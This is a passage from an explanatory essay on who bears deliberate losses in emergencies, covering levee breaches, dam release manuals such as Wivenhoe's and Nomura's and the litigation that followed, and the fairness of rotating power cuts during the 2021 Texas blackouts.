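Accidental breaks still relieve other places, as they did around Cairo before the floodway existed. The Len Small levee, a private levee upstream of Cairo in Illinois, used to fail in most large floods. Each failure lowered the river and took pressure off the Commerce levee across the river in Missouri, which protects more than two million acres. The owners strengthened the Len Small levee in the 1980s. In the 1993 flood it held at a level where it would normally have failed, and the river rose to within a few feet of the top of the Commerce levee.

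The Len Small levee in effect worked as a fuse plug, but nobody had approved that use or paid the people behind it for the right to flood their land. It broke about half a day before the Birds Point explosion in 2011 and again in January 2016, when the flood reached about 125 buildings, including 50 to 60 homes, according to the National Weather Service. Those losses may have spared other people, but they did not result from a sacrifice decision.

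Some deliberate breaches are improvised. In April 2011 a levee board in Dyer County, Tennessee, expected the river to flow over its levee. It voted to cut an opening at the downstream end so that water could back in slowly instead of pouring over the upstream end. The board was flooding its own district to reduce the damage there, so it didn't have to choose between one community and another.

### China's flood detention areas

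China floods chosen land on a much larger scale. It has nearly a hundred national flood detention areas, many of which contain towns and villages. Under the Flood Control Law, national, river-basin or provincial authorities may order an area's use when the river reaches the level or flow set in an approved plan. Nobody may obstruct or delay the order, and local governments can enforce it, which leaves little room for a last-minute lawsuit like Missouri's.

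In the summer of 2023, the remains of Typhoon Doksuri brought extreme rain to Beijing and the surrounding province of Hebei. Hebei opened seven flood detention areas, two of which include parts of Zhuozhou, a city south-west of Beijing that flooded badly. The province's Communist Party secretary said Hebei should serve as a "moat" for the capital, which angered many people who had lost their homes. Zhuozhou lies where several rivers come down from the mountains, so some of it would probably have flooded anyway, and residents can't easily tell how much of the damage came from the decision to open the detention areas.

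The difference affects compensation, because national rules issued in 2000 cover registered residents of the detention areas when the authorities use those areas. Residents receive 50 to 70 per cent of a crop's average annual value over the previous three years, and 70 per cent of flood damage to a house. For farm machinery and major household goods, the usual rate is half the loss. Residents get nothing for machinery or goods they could have moved after an evacuation order but left behind.

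At Birds Point, the government had instead paid once, decades earlier, an average of $17 an acre for the original rights. Some of those who owned the land in 2011 sued for more after the flood. China's method costs the government more each time it floods an area, which gives officials a financial reason to hesitate. The money also goes to the people living there when the water arrives.

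## Dam release rules and the choice of whom to flood

Operators of a gated dam can revise a sacrifice decision every hour by adjusting the gates. The general at Birds Point could open his levee only once, so he needed a rule for when to open it. A dam operator needs a rule for how much water to release throughout the flood, and may later have to send downstream the water that was held back earlier.

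### A small flood now or a large one later

The calculation starts from a simple balance:

change in storage = inflow − release

Suppose a dam has room for another 100 million cubic metres, and the river is bringing in 3,000 cubic metres a second (m³/s). If operators release 1,000 m³/s, they store the other 2,000, and the dam fills in about 13.9 hours. They must then release everything that arrives, so the flow downstream jumps to 3,000 m³/s. If they release 1,800 m³/s from the start, they flood some low land immediately, but the dam takes about 23.1 hours to fill.

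The better choice depends on how long the flood lasts, which nobody knows at the start.

| Flood lasts | Releasing 1,000 m³/s | Releasing 1,800 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Never exceeds 1,000 | Never exceeds 1,800 |
| 18 hours | 3,000 for the last 4.1 hours | Never exceeds 1,800 |
| 30 hours | 3,000 for the last 16.1 hours | 3,000 for the last 6.9 hours |

The larger release helps most in a medium-length flood. In a short flood, it puts water on land that could have stayed dry. In a very long flood, the river reaches 3,000 m³/s either way, but the larger release gives people nine more hours to leave.

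Suppose a flood will last either 12 or 18 hours. A flow of 1,000 m³/s does no damage, 1,800 does $10 million and 3,000 does $100 million. Releasing 1,800 instead of 1,000 costs $10 million in the short flood but saves $90 million in the longer one by avoiding a flow of 3,000, so it lowers the average damage if the longer flood is more than 10% likely. But the people on low land bear the $10 million every time, even when nobody else was in danger. Storing water can also flood people upstream, as it did behind Houston's reservoirs in 2017.

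### How a manual settles the trade

A water control manual turns this trade-off into instructions. It divides the reservoir into zones by lake level, usually with water supply at the bottom and room for floods above. It reserves some space at the top because water flowing over an earth or rock dam can wash the dam away. It also sets flow limits at places downstream, ranks the operators' aims in case they conflict, and specifies whether operators may act on forecast rain.

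Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, had a manual of this kind in January 2011. The dam's reservoir is full for water supply at 67.0 metres above the national datum, roughly sea level. Above that level, it can hold another 1,180 million cubic metres of floodwater before the first of three fuse plugs gives way at 75.7 metres and lets water out that nobody can control.

Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2009) put the safety of the dam first. Protecting urban areas came second and limiting disruption to rural life third, followed by ending the flood with a full reservoir and protecting wildlife. Seqwater, the state-owned company that runs the dam, gave its engineers four strategies:

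| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Limit on flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | Release of 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74.0 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting urban areas | 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill, or the natural peaks if lower |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74.0 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill, where possible |
| W4 | Above 74.0 m | Protect the dam | None |

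Lowood and Moggill are river gauges between the dam and the city. Strategy W1 also set the order in which bridges would be sacrificed. Engineers first tried to keep Twin Bridges open by holding the river to 50 m³/s. As the lake rose, they let the river close one crossing after another until only the Mt Crosby Weir and Fernvale bridges were open. Those two close at about 1,900 and 2,000 m³/s, respectively.

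The manual required engineers to choose a strategy based on predicted lake levels and river flows, using "the best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available". The senior engineer could depart from the procedures to meet the manual's aims, after trying to consult Seqwater's chairperson and the head of the responsible state department. Engineers who followed the manual were protected from legal liability.

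### Brisbane, January 2011

In *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, Ford and Gardner (2021) reconstructed the engineers' decisions day by day. On 2 January, after an earlier flood, the engineers closed the gates with the lake 10 centimetres above full. Forecasters expected at most 10 millimetres of rain over the next four days, and volunteers were free that weekend to rescue lungfish from the pool below the spillway.

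The forecast worsened the next day. Releases began again on the afternoon of 7 January, and on 9 January the engineers were holding them at about 1,400 m³/s, low enough to keep the last two bridges open. That morning's forecast was for 40 to 60 millimetres of rain over the next 24 hours, but more than 140 millimetres fell.

At nine that evening, after heavy rain, the engineers expected the lake to peak at 73.0 metres, which fell under W2 or W3. A model run that night with the latest forecast rain put the peak at 75.11 metres, well into W4. The choice of rainfall input could therefore decide whether the engineers had to give priority to protecting the city or the dam.

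Early the next morning, a manager at Brisbane City Council told the engineers that the river would start to cause urban damage at 3,500 m³/s, below the manual's figure of 4,000. He later said that even 3,500 would submerge more than 300 properties. The engineers paused opening the gates for about five hours. The flow into the lake had meanwhile reached 10,095 m³/s.

A second, higher peak of 11,561 m³/s arrived on the afternoon of 11 January. The engineers raised the release from 3,500 m³/s at 10 a.m. to 7,464 m³/s at 7 p.m. Early the next day the river's flow at Moggill reached about 10,700 m³/s, and large parts of Brisbane and the neighbouring city of Ipswich flooded.

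Much of this flood would have happened however the dam was operated. Simulations for the later court case estimated that rivers joining below the dam would have produced a peak of about 5,800 m³/s at Moggill even with no releases. The best alternative release plan that expert witnesses could construct from the information available at the time gave a peak of about 8,300 m³/s, an estimated reduction of a little under a quarter.

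### The inquiry and a contradiction in the manual

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry (2012) found that the engineers had not complied with the manual. According to Claims Journal (2012), the inquiry also found that they had used the wrong strategy before the flooding. It asked the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission to investigate three of the engineers over their reports and testimony about their actions.

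The Crime and Misconduct Commission cleared all three. Its adviser, a retired appeal judge, found that the manual's flowchart contradicted its definition of W2. The flowchart led to W2 if the river was likely to stay below 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 m³/s at Moggill. The definition also required the river to stay below the peak it would have reached without any water from the dam. An engineer following the flowchart could honestly believe he was in W2 while his releases broke that second limit. In the adviser's view, this contradiction explained the engineers' inconsistent accounts, so those accounts were not evidence of an offence.

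### How two courts read the same manual

A flooded sporting goods shop, Rodriguez & Sons, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued in New South Wales because Queensland then had no procedure for class actions. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the NSW Supreme Court found the state of Queensland and two state-owned companies, Seqwater and SunWater, liable for the engineers' negligence.

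He read the manual as requiring the engineers to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy and setting releases, and to give urban areas priority over rural bridges. In his view they had done neither, and so had to make very large releases on 11 January to save the dam. He described their conduct as "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted".

Much of the case concerned how to predict the lake level. The trial judge held that engineers should assume no releases, because the manual specified the "maximum" level. Suppose the lake is at 68.5 metres and forecasters expect 800 million cubic metres to flow in over four days. Each extra metre of depth holds roughly 136 million cubic metres, so with no releases the lake would reach about 74.4 metres and W4 would apply. If the engineers released 1,400 m³/s throughout, they would let out 484 million cubic metres, the lake would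 peak at about 70.8 metres, and W2 or W3 would apply.

In September 2021 the Court of Appeal decided that the manual referred to the level the lake would actually reach, taking releases into account. Engineers had to reassess their strategy throughout a flood, and the judges saw no reason why engineers should consider uncertain future rain but ignore releases they controlled themselves. According to Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiff's solicitors, the court also objected that the trial judge's assumption would push engineers to protect the city from flooding when it was in no danger.

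The appeal judges also applied a more lenient legal test. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if no such authority could properly consider its conduct reasonable. The judges called the manual "a practical document addressed to engineers, not lawyers", as quoted in Hearsay, a journal for Queensland barristers. They accepted that conditions late on 7 January supported a move to W2 or W3, but not that every competent engineer would have made it.

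Seqwater won the appeal. In April 2022, the High Court refused to hear the case. SunWater and the state had already settled. The Court of Appeal had rejected Seqwater's separate ground of appeal about weather forecasts, so the reversal did not depend on allowing engineers to ignore forecasts.

The trial judge treated the manual more like a relay setting. On that reading, a prediction leads to a strategy, which limits the release. On the appeal court's reading, two competent engineers could follow the manual with the same forecast and still flood different people. The appeal court's reading suits a flood nobody has seen before, but it gives people downstream much less idea of what to expect.

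### A manual that waits for the rain

Seqwater has since removed the duty to base releases on forecast rain, and its *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024) requires engineers to base them on rain that has already fallen. Engineers may use forecasts to decide when to staff the operations centre, or to judge whether the rain is nearly over, but not to calculate the flow for a release plan. Before a flood begins, they may not use a forecast as a reason to lower the lake below its full level.

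Ending a flood with a full reservoir has also moved from fourth to second in the ranking of aims, above flood protection downstream. This matters most before and after a flood, when engineers might otherwise release drinking water to make room for more rain. When engineers predict that the lake will peak more than half a metre above full, a curve sets the target flow at Moggill, which rises with the predicted peak. If the lake is very likely to reach 75 metres, the safety of the dam takes priority.

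Rural bridges have lost most of their protection. Under the rules for limiting floods, the only bridges operators now consider are Fernvale and Mt Crosby Weir, and only while the predicted peak is less than three metres above full. Seqwater says it changed the strategy in 2014 to improve protection for urban areas.

McMahon (2018), in *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe dam*, argued that disregarding forecasts was a mistake. Engineers who plan only for rain that has already fallen are in effect predicting that no more will fall, which is usually a worse prediction during a storm than the official forecast. He recommended that they act on the most probable forecast, make some provision for heavier rain, and adjust their plans as the rain arrives.

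In the 2014 study that McMahon was criticizing, the state government had already argued that forecasts were too unreliable over an area the size of the dam's catchment, especially for intense rain. An accurate flow model needs the depth and timing of rain on a grid of about five kilometres, but weather models used much coarser grids. The government also warned that larger early releases could flood houses unnecessarily.

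A forecast too crude to set an exact release can still be better than assuming the rain has stopped. But the study's simulations support its caution about small floods, since extra storage space in the dam offered little benefit in minor floods, and might do harm, though it could help considerably in major ones. McMahon accepted that early releases would follow the same pattern. A manual that waits for rain before releasing water therefore favours people who suffer in frequent small floods over people who suffer only in rare large ones.

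Forecasts still affect the preparations. Seqwater opened its flood operations centre at 7 a.m. on 23 February 2022, more than two days before conditions met the manual's definition of a flood. The engineers can also release water before a storm if the minister declares a temporary lower level for the lake, so a politician decides whether to risk drinking water.

### Nomura Dam, July 2018

Japan has a formal procedure for the sudden jump in the worked example. When a dam is nearly full, operators switch to an emergency operation and raise the release until it matches the inflow. The release may not exceed the inflow, according to *野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの操作に関わる情報提供等に関する検証等の場 設立趣旨*, the infrastructure ministry's statement on its review of two dams on the Hiji River in Ehime prefecture.

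The limit ensures that peak outflow from the dam does not exceed peak inflow, but it does not make the rise downstream gradual. Without a dam, the river would rise along with the storm, whereas people below a full dam may see little change for hours and then get most of the rise at once.

Nomura Dam is the upper of the two. According to Sumi, engineers designed it for a flood that peaked at 1,300 m³/s. Under the original rule, operators began holding water back when inflow reached 500 m³/s and gradually raised the release to at most 1,000 m³/s. The ministry revised the rule in 1996 after a severe flood in 1995.

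Before the storm of July 2018, the operators lowered the lake to make extra room. That space normally holds water for supply, so they first had to get the water users' consent, an official told the review panel (MLIT, *第1回野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの操作に関わる情報提供等に関する検証等の場 議事録*, 2018). They also had to lower the lake slowly enough to keep people downstream safe.

The dam still filled within five or six hours, according to *2018年夏の西日本豪雨 洪水防止ダム8基が機能喪失* (2019), an article by a group that campaigns against dams. The release rose to about 1,800 m³/s, well above the peak of the flood the dam was built to control. Five people died downstream and about 650 homes flooded. Below Kanogawa, the second dam, three people died and about 4,600 homes flooded. Six other Japanese dams filled during the storm.

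The Hiji rose so fast that staff who had arrived early at nurseries along the river got out just before the water came in, as Nakano, Kanai and Takahashi (2019) found in *平成30年7月豪雨による肱川の氾濫と保育所での避難行動分析*. Five nurseries flooded. If the river had risen a little later in the morning, children might have been inside.

The ministry had sent local agencies several notices during the storm, and its panel examined whether officials and residents could act on them. MLIT's *第３回 野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの操作に関わる情報提供等に関する検証等の場 議事要旨* (2018) records members' advice that towns base evacuation orders on the dam's releases as well as the river level, and allow for the time people need to leave. A river gauge is a poor guide below a dam that is about to fill, because it may still show a modest flow.

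MLIT's *平成30年7月豪雨を受けたこれまでの野村ダム・鹿野川ダムの取組について* (2019) lists several changes the ministry had made at Kanogawa by July 2019. Staff now email forecasts to local authorities and have strengthened their telephone hotlines. They also include in release notices how full the flood storage is and what effect the release may have downstream.

Changing the release rule is harder. One panel member, Suzuki, concluded that no operator following the existing rule could have prevented a flood on this scale. This conclusion defends the operators, but residents were disputing the rule itself. The panel thought that upgrading Kanogawa Dam and working on the river channel would allow better operation, but that any new rule would need agreement across the whole basin. It considered forecasts not good enough for a rule that varied with the size and location of each storm.

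*Research on the Operation Rule of Kanogawa Dam* (Funahashi and Oki, 2019) proposed comparing rules by the average damage each would cause per year. For each rule, analysts estimate the damage from floods of many sizes, weight each estimate by the flood's probability, and add the results. A rule with a lower average may still move losses from one town to another, so this comparison cannot replace the agreement the panel wanted.

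Thirty-one residents sued the national and local governments for about 538 million yen, blaming deficient operating procedures and poor evacuation information. A court in Matsuyama rejected their claim, according to *Locals Lose Suit over Dam Discharges in Western Japan Rain Disaster*, and the residents plan to appeal.

### When a forecast sets the release

Under forecast-informed reservoir operations, the manual lets operators store or release water based on the weather forecast for the coming days. In the worked example, suppose forecasters give 24 hours' warning while inflow is still near zero. Operators who release a harmless 1,000 m³/s throughout that day free 86.4 million cubic metres of storage. When the flood arrives, they can hold the release at 1,000 m³/s for 25.9 hours without flooding anyone during that time. That is longer than they could have held a release of 1,800 m³/s without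 a warning.

If operators release water ahead of forecast rain and the rain doesn't come, people who rely on the reservoir lose part of their supply. This explains why the operators at Nomura needed consent and why Wivenhoe's manual forbids such releases. A region with plentiful water can accept more false alarms than one coming out of a drought.

Some dam operators had accepted that risk years ago. McMahon reports that operators of the Murray-Goulburn system in south-eastern Australia used four-day rainfall forecasts to decide on early releases. In the United States, he says, the Army Corps of Engineers had been legally barred from using forecasts but moved towards forecast-based operation after the 1997 floods. He also cites a Corps study that found no false alarms among forecasts of major events, which experts attributed to the largest storms being visible well in advance. The finding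 is less reassuring for medium-sized storms, where a small forecast error can determine whether the dam fills.

Forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Suppose 8 of 50 runs, or 16 per cent, predict a flood that would fill the dam. The dam would then release water downstream early under a rule with a 10 per cent risk threshold, but not under one with a 25 per cent threshold. Someone also has to choose the model, how many days ahead to look, and how to convert rain into river flow, and each choice can change whether a storm's estimated risk crosses the threshold.

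The 2009 Wivenhoe manual called for the "best" forecast but left several questions about it open. The Queensland inquiry recommended that a technical review define the term, test the reliability of forecasts one, three and five days ahead, and determine how to use multiple model runs. It also wanted the new manual to address how much discretion engineers should have and when they might release water ahead of a flood, according to BNHCRC, an Australian research centre for natural hazards.

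A more precise manual would shift some of the engineers' discretion during a flood to the people who build and adjust the forecasting model. Residents can compare a lake level with a published trigger, but few could work out why a model's risk estimate was 9 per cent instead of 11. A weather agency that upgrades its model could also change which storms lead to an early release, and so who is flooded, without anyone amending the manual.

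## How the order of sacrifice is chosen and who bears the loss

Wivenhoe Dam's 2009 manual required engineers to let rural bridges flood before houses in Brisbane, on the judgement that a closed bridge does less harm than a flooded house. Britain's rota for power cuts exempts essential services and shares the cuts equally among everyone else. Both principles sound fair, but they could impose the loss on different people in the same emergency.

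### Three feeders, three hours

Suppose feeders A, B and C carry the same load, and one of them has to be off in each of the next three hours. An hour without power does 1 unit of harm on A, 2 on B and 6 on C, perhaps because more people on C rely on medical equipment at home.

| Principle | Hours off | Total harm | Worst harm to one feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | A for three | 3 | 3 |
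| Equal turns | A, B and C for one each | 9 | 6 |
| Smallest worst loss | A for two, B for one | 4 | 2 |

Cutting A every time gives the lowest total harm, but its residents lose power for three hours while nobody else loses any. Taking equal turns divides the hours evenly but triples the total harm, and two-thirds of it falls on C. The last plan adds only one unit to the lowest total, and no more than 2 units fall on any feeder.

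The last plan follows a principle called leximin. Planners first make the worst outcome as good as they can, then improve the second worst without harming the worst, and so on. The worst off here are those who lose most in this emergency. A planner who also considered how people were living before the blackout might choose differently.

Giving priority to essential services requires much less information. If the operator exempts C because it supplies a hospital, and cuts A and B for an hour and a half each, the total harm is 4.5 and the worst loss is 3. The total is half what it would be if all three took equal turns, and the operator only had to know that C was a bad feeder to cut.

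Landowners can rarely take turns bearing flood losses. A floodway stays in the same place, so the people who own land in it are flooded first every time.

An operator can also pay people to be cut off first. If residents of A would accept 1 unit for each hour without power, paying them 1.5 keeps the total harm at 3 and leaves them better off. But cutting the feeder would also cut off residents who had refused the money. Payment therefore works best for a factory with its own supply, or for appliances that a company can switch off remotely.

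Voluntary reductions also depend on offering households enough money. Texas ranks 31st among the states in households' capacity to reduce demand on request, according to *An Assessment of ERCOTs Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* (2026) by the consulting firm Brattle. Brattle found that electricity retailers earn little from these reductions, so they can offer households only low payments. Higher payments would attract more volunteers, though people who are short of money would probably still volunteer first.

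### Putting a price on an hour without power

Minimizing total harm requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is the value of lost load, an estimate of the harm from an interruption in money per unit of energy. If a family would pay $8 to avoid a one-hour outage and would have used 2 kilowatt-hours in that time, its value of lost load is $4 per kilowatt-hour, or $4,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

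That is close to the average for Texas households in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024). The study asked households what they would pay to avoid an outage and businesses what one would cost them. These are the results per MWh, for an outage on a weekday afternoon without warning:

| Length of outage | Homes | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | All customers |
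|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 |

Small businesses have such a high figure because they use little electricity, so even a moderate financial loss in an outage is large per megawatt-hour. An operator who ranked feeders by the one-hour figures would cut 168 MW of homes before 1 MW of small businesses.

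ERCOT commissioned the survey to get a figure for planning, such as deciding how much reliability is worth paying for, rather than for that purpose. The state's regulator adopted the results for its work on market design, according to Brattle's *Estimating the Value of Electricity Reliability*.

Using such figures to choose feeders would raise a more serious problem, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Suppose the residents of A, B and C would all suffer equally, and the values of 1, 2 and 6 differ only because C is rich and A is poor. Minimizing the total measured loss would then cut off A for all three hours. Minimizing the worst measured loss would still cut off A for two hours and never cut off C. Equal turns avoid the problem because they don't use the figures.

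PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) criticizes existing estimates of outage losses, which analysts often base on income and property values. RMI's *Power Outages Cost More Than We Account For* warns that applying survey results from one place to another can hide differences in income and local conditions. Flood planners who counted only property damage would have the same problem in a poor city like Cairo.

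A single average for all homes avoids ranking rich households above poor ones. Brattle also weighted its Texas responses so that households above and below the median income counted in proportion to their numbers. The weighting corrects for hearing from too few poor households, but not for their having less to spend. The remaining bias would matter most if a utility estimated a separate value for each neighbourhood.

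These estimates also handle outage length poorly, because an operator who relied on them would leave one neighbourhood off rather than rotate the outages. In the Texas results, the value of lost load for homes falls from $3,964 per MWh in a one-hour outage to $1,091 in a 16-hour one. Cutting 1 MW of homes for an hour in each of 16 neighbourhoods would therefore cost about $63,000, while cutting 1 MW in one neighbourhood for 16 hours would cost about $17,000.

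Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) explains that Britain's official value of lost load is based on questions about fairly short outages. It therefore misses harms that arise only in long ones. A household can keep warm with coats for an hour, but after two days the pipes may have burst and the food may be gone. The hypothermia deaths in Texas in 2021 suggest how severe these harms can be.

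### Who lost power in Texas

Most public records of the 2021 Texas blackouts counted outages by county, and a county can have millions of residents, so researchers needed another measure to find out which neighbourhoods lost power.

Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used night-time satellite images. They divided the state into squares about 450 metres across and compared each square's brightness during four nights of the storm with its brightness over the previous 13 months. If a square was much darker than usual, they counted everyone in it as having lost power. They then grouped the results by census block group, an area that in Texas usually has fewer than 2,000 people.

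About 33 per cent of people lost power in the areas with the largest minority populations, compared with 18 to 19 per cent in predominantly white areas. Shah et al. concluded that mostly minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times more likely to lose power.

Poorer areas were not cut off more often than richer ones. The share of people affected was between 22 and 24 per cent at every income level. When the researchers compared areas within the same county and allowed for race, the odds of losing power rose by about 7.8 per cent for each extra $10,000 of median household income. Wealthy areas with large minority populations were the most likely to lose power, with a predicted probability of 70 to 80 per cent, compared with 30 to 35 per cent in the wealthiest white areas. Race made little difference among poor areas.

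The satellite method agreed fairly well with other records. Its estimates for 51 postal areas in Austin closely followed the utility's counts. Around Houston, voltage sensors on the ground confirmed outages in nearly 89 per cent of the places it marked as dark, but it missed about a quarter of the places that had one. Clouds covered a fifth of the state's image squares on all four nights. People who left home to stay somewhere warmer would also have made their neighbourhood look darker.

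A satellite image cannot show whether a street is dark because an operator opened the breaker or because ice brought down the line. Shah et al. tried to account for this by recording which areas belonged to ERCOT's grid, where most of the ordered cuts took place. In one version of their model, those areas had up to three times the odds of an interruption. When they compared areas within the same county, the odds were about 35 per cent lower. The study is good evidence that minority areas lost power more often, but because these results are so unstable, it is weak evidence that utilities' choices were the reason.

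The size of the racial gap also depends on how researchers measure it. An earlier analysis published by the Rockefeller Foundation, which also funded Shah's study, found that 47 per cent of people in areas with large minority populations had a blackout, compared with 10 to 11 per cent in predominantly white areas. *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023), from Columbia University's National Center for Disaster Preparedness, summarizes that analysis and a study by Columbia and Stanford researchers, which found that Black households had 1.7 times the odds of white households of losing power for at least 24 consecutive hours.

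A University of Houston survey found a much smaller gap, with 72 per cent of Black and Latino respondents losing power, against 66 per cent of white respondents. Survey and satellite findings may both be correct. Asking whether people lost power at all counts a one-hour outage the same as a three-day one, while a satellite that passes once a night is more likely to detect the longer outage. If that explains the discrepancy, the groups differed more in how long they lost power than in whether they lost it.

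### The view from Austin and Houston

Utility records measure outages more directly than satellite images do. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, reported Austin Energy's figures for the morning of 16 February, which the utility described as the peak of the crisis. Across the utility, 43 per cent of customers had no power. In two postal areas of East Austin, where many Black and Latino residents have historically lived, the figure was 62 to 77 per cent. In the neighbouring area covering downtown, it was 8 per cent.

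But some postal areas, including wealthy suburbs on the edge of the city, lost 89 to 100 per cent of their supply. Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the utility's territory, so the contrast between downtown and East Austin, though real, did not describe the whole city. The figures cover a single morning and do not separate the circuits that staff switched off from those the storm damaged.

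Two studies of Harris County, which includes Houston, had different results. *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021) reports more disruption in neighbourhoods with larger shares of low-income and minority residents. Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, inferred outages from drops in mobile phone activity and found no significant difference between social groups across the county as a whole.

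Coleman and colleagues then looked only at the worst-hit neighbourhoods, where activity had fallen by at least 70 per cent. The poorest quarter of these took two to three days longer to recover. The finding is plausible, since differences in outage length would be clearest where outages were severe. But they chose this subset after finding nothing in the full sample, which makes a chance result more likely.

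They also compared the Texas outages with those after Hurricane Ida in Louisiana, where wind brought down the lines. By one index of inequality, the managed outages in Texas were 3.5 per cent more unequal than the outages in one part of Louisiana and 19.8 per cent more unequal than those in another. By a second measure, which compares neighbouring areas, the outages in inland Louisiana were more unequal than those in Texas, so it is too early to conclude that deliberate cuts spread losses less evenly than storms do.

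The utilities' switching records could settle much of this, because they would show which feeders staff opened, when, and for how long. Utilities in San Antonio and Houston declined to give reporters figures by neighbourhood. Oncor's chief executive told legislators that outages had affected the historically Black south side and the historically white north side of Dallas about equally, but the company had no breakdown by postal area.

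### How a neutral rule favours some streets

A rule can produce a pattern like the one in Austin even if nobody considers race or income. Suppose a city has two districts with ten equal feeders each. Hospitals, police stations and water works are on eight of the downtown feeders but only two of the eastern ones. The operator exempts those ten and has to shed the equivalent of eight feeders from the other ten. If it rotates the outages equally, each unprotected feeder is off 80 per cent of the time. On average, the eastern district is then without power 64 per cent of the time and downtown 16 per cent.

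Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told Skibell and Lee that customers who keep power because they share a feeder with a hospital are "essentially freeloading". The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that critical facilities are less common in poor communities and in mostly Black and Hispanic ones. Officials in East Austin trace this to the city's history of segregation, including a 1928 plan that set up a "Negro District" east of downtown.

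The statewide evidence for this explanation is weaker than the story suggests. Shah et al. found that having a critical facility reduced an area's odds of an interruption by only 16 per cent. That would lower a 30 per cent chance to about 26 per cent, a reduction far too small to account for the racial gap. However, their data showed only whether a facility stood in the same census area, not which homes shared its feeder. A hospital's feeder may keep power on in the next area while much of the hospital's own area loses it. The effect of sharing a feeder could therefore be larger, but measuring it would require circuit maps.

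Even when a utility cuts everyone's power for the same number of hours, some people can be in much greater danger than others. The Texas Tribune described families in poorly insulated homes who could not afford a hotel, and residents without cars who could not reach a warming centre. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans made up 57 per cent of the population but 72 per cent of reported carbon monoxide poisonings, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness.

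Smaller circuits would exempt fewer of a hospital's neighbours from blackouts, and smart meters could in principle switch off individual homes. But the Texas blackouts of 2021 would have required millions of such switching requests, and the supporting computer systems could handle only a couple of thousand a day, Joshua Rhodes of the University of Texas told Skibell and Lee.

### Algorithms that share out the hours

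If a utility could switch each home separately, it would still have to decide which homes to connect at the same time. Suppose a supply of 3 kilowatts (kW) has to serve one household that needs 2 kW and two that need 1 kW each. Any two of the three can run together, so connecting each possible pair for a third of the time gives every household power two-thirds of the time. The more obvious method, splitting them into two groups and alternating, gives every household power only half the time.

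Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing*, turned this observation into a general method. They treated each group of connected households as a bin with limited room and placed every household in several bins instead of one. They proved that some finite number of placements per household always gives the best equal division of time, and that this number has an upper limit that depends only on the number of households. Finding the best packing is too slow for large problems, so they used quick approximations. On data from 367 Nigerian households, these gave the least-connected household more hours than earlier methods.

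Giving households equal time connected can give them unequal amounts of electricity. If two households need 3 kW and 5 kW and take turns using a 5 kW supply, half an hour each gives them 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatt-hours. To give both the same energy, the utility would connect the smaller user for five-eighths of the hour and the larger user for three-eighths. A large user might be a rich family with air conditioning or a poor one with eight people in a badly insulated house, so neither kind of equality reliably favours the needy. Baghel and colleagues proved that their limit on repetitions no longer holds for equal energy, so they had to rely on rules of thumb.

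The wiring also constrains the choice of which households to disconnect. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) requires every connected household to have a live path back to the power station. In one of its examples, the supply can serve only two of three households at once. Households 1 and 2 share a line, with household 1 nearer the station, and household 3 has its own line. Household 2 can therefore have power only when household 1 does. The best possible plan gives households 2 and 3 power half the time each, and household 1 power all the time.

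The later steps of leximin also matter here. A plan that cut household 1 off whenever household 3 was on would be just as good for the two worst off, but leximin rules it out because household 1 would lose half its hours and nobody would gain. Household 1 is like the hospital's neighbours in Austin, who kept their power because of where they were on the network. In this example, at least, cutting household 1 off would not help anyone else.

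Hartman and colleagues proved that finding the fairest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. If the network branches like a tree, without loops, a computer can get as close to the fairest plan as the operator wants in reasonable time. Many distribution networks operate this way. The larger obstacle is that the model assumes each household has a fixed demand, gains nothing from a partial supply, and cares only about total hours connected. It therefore counts losing power every night in January as no worse than losing the same number of hours at any other time.

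### What fairness costs

Engineers often use the price of fairness, (U − F) ÷ U, to measure the share of benefit lost by choosing a fair plan over the most efficient one. Here U is the total benefit under the most efficient plan and F is the total benefit under the fair plan. In the three-feeder example, uninterrupted power for three hours would be worth 27 units. The most efficient plan keeps 24 of them, equal turns keep 18, and the plan with the smallest worst loss keeps 23. The price of fairness is therefore 25 per cent for equal turns and about 4 per cent for the plan with the smallest worst loss.

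The same plans look much worse if one counts the harm instead of the benefit. Taking equal turns triples the harm, and minimizing the worst loss raises it by a third. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on sharing local networks, much of it about limiting the output of solar panels. They found no common definition of fairness, and few studies that reported how much was lost to achieve it. They noted that the network company usually bears this loss, but customers in well-connected places may also give up some of their advantage.

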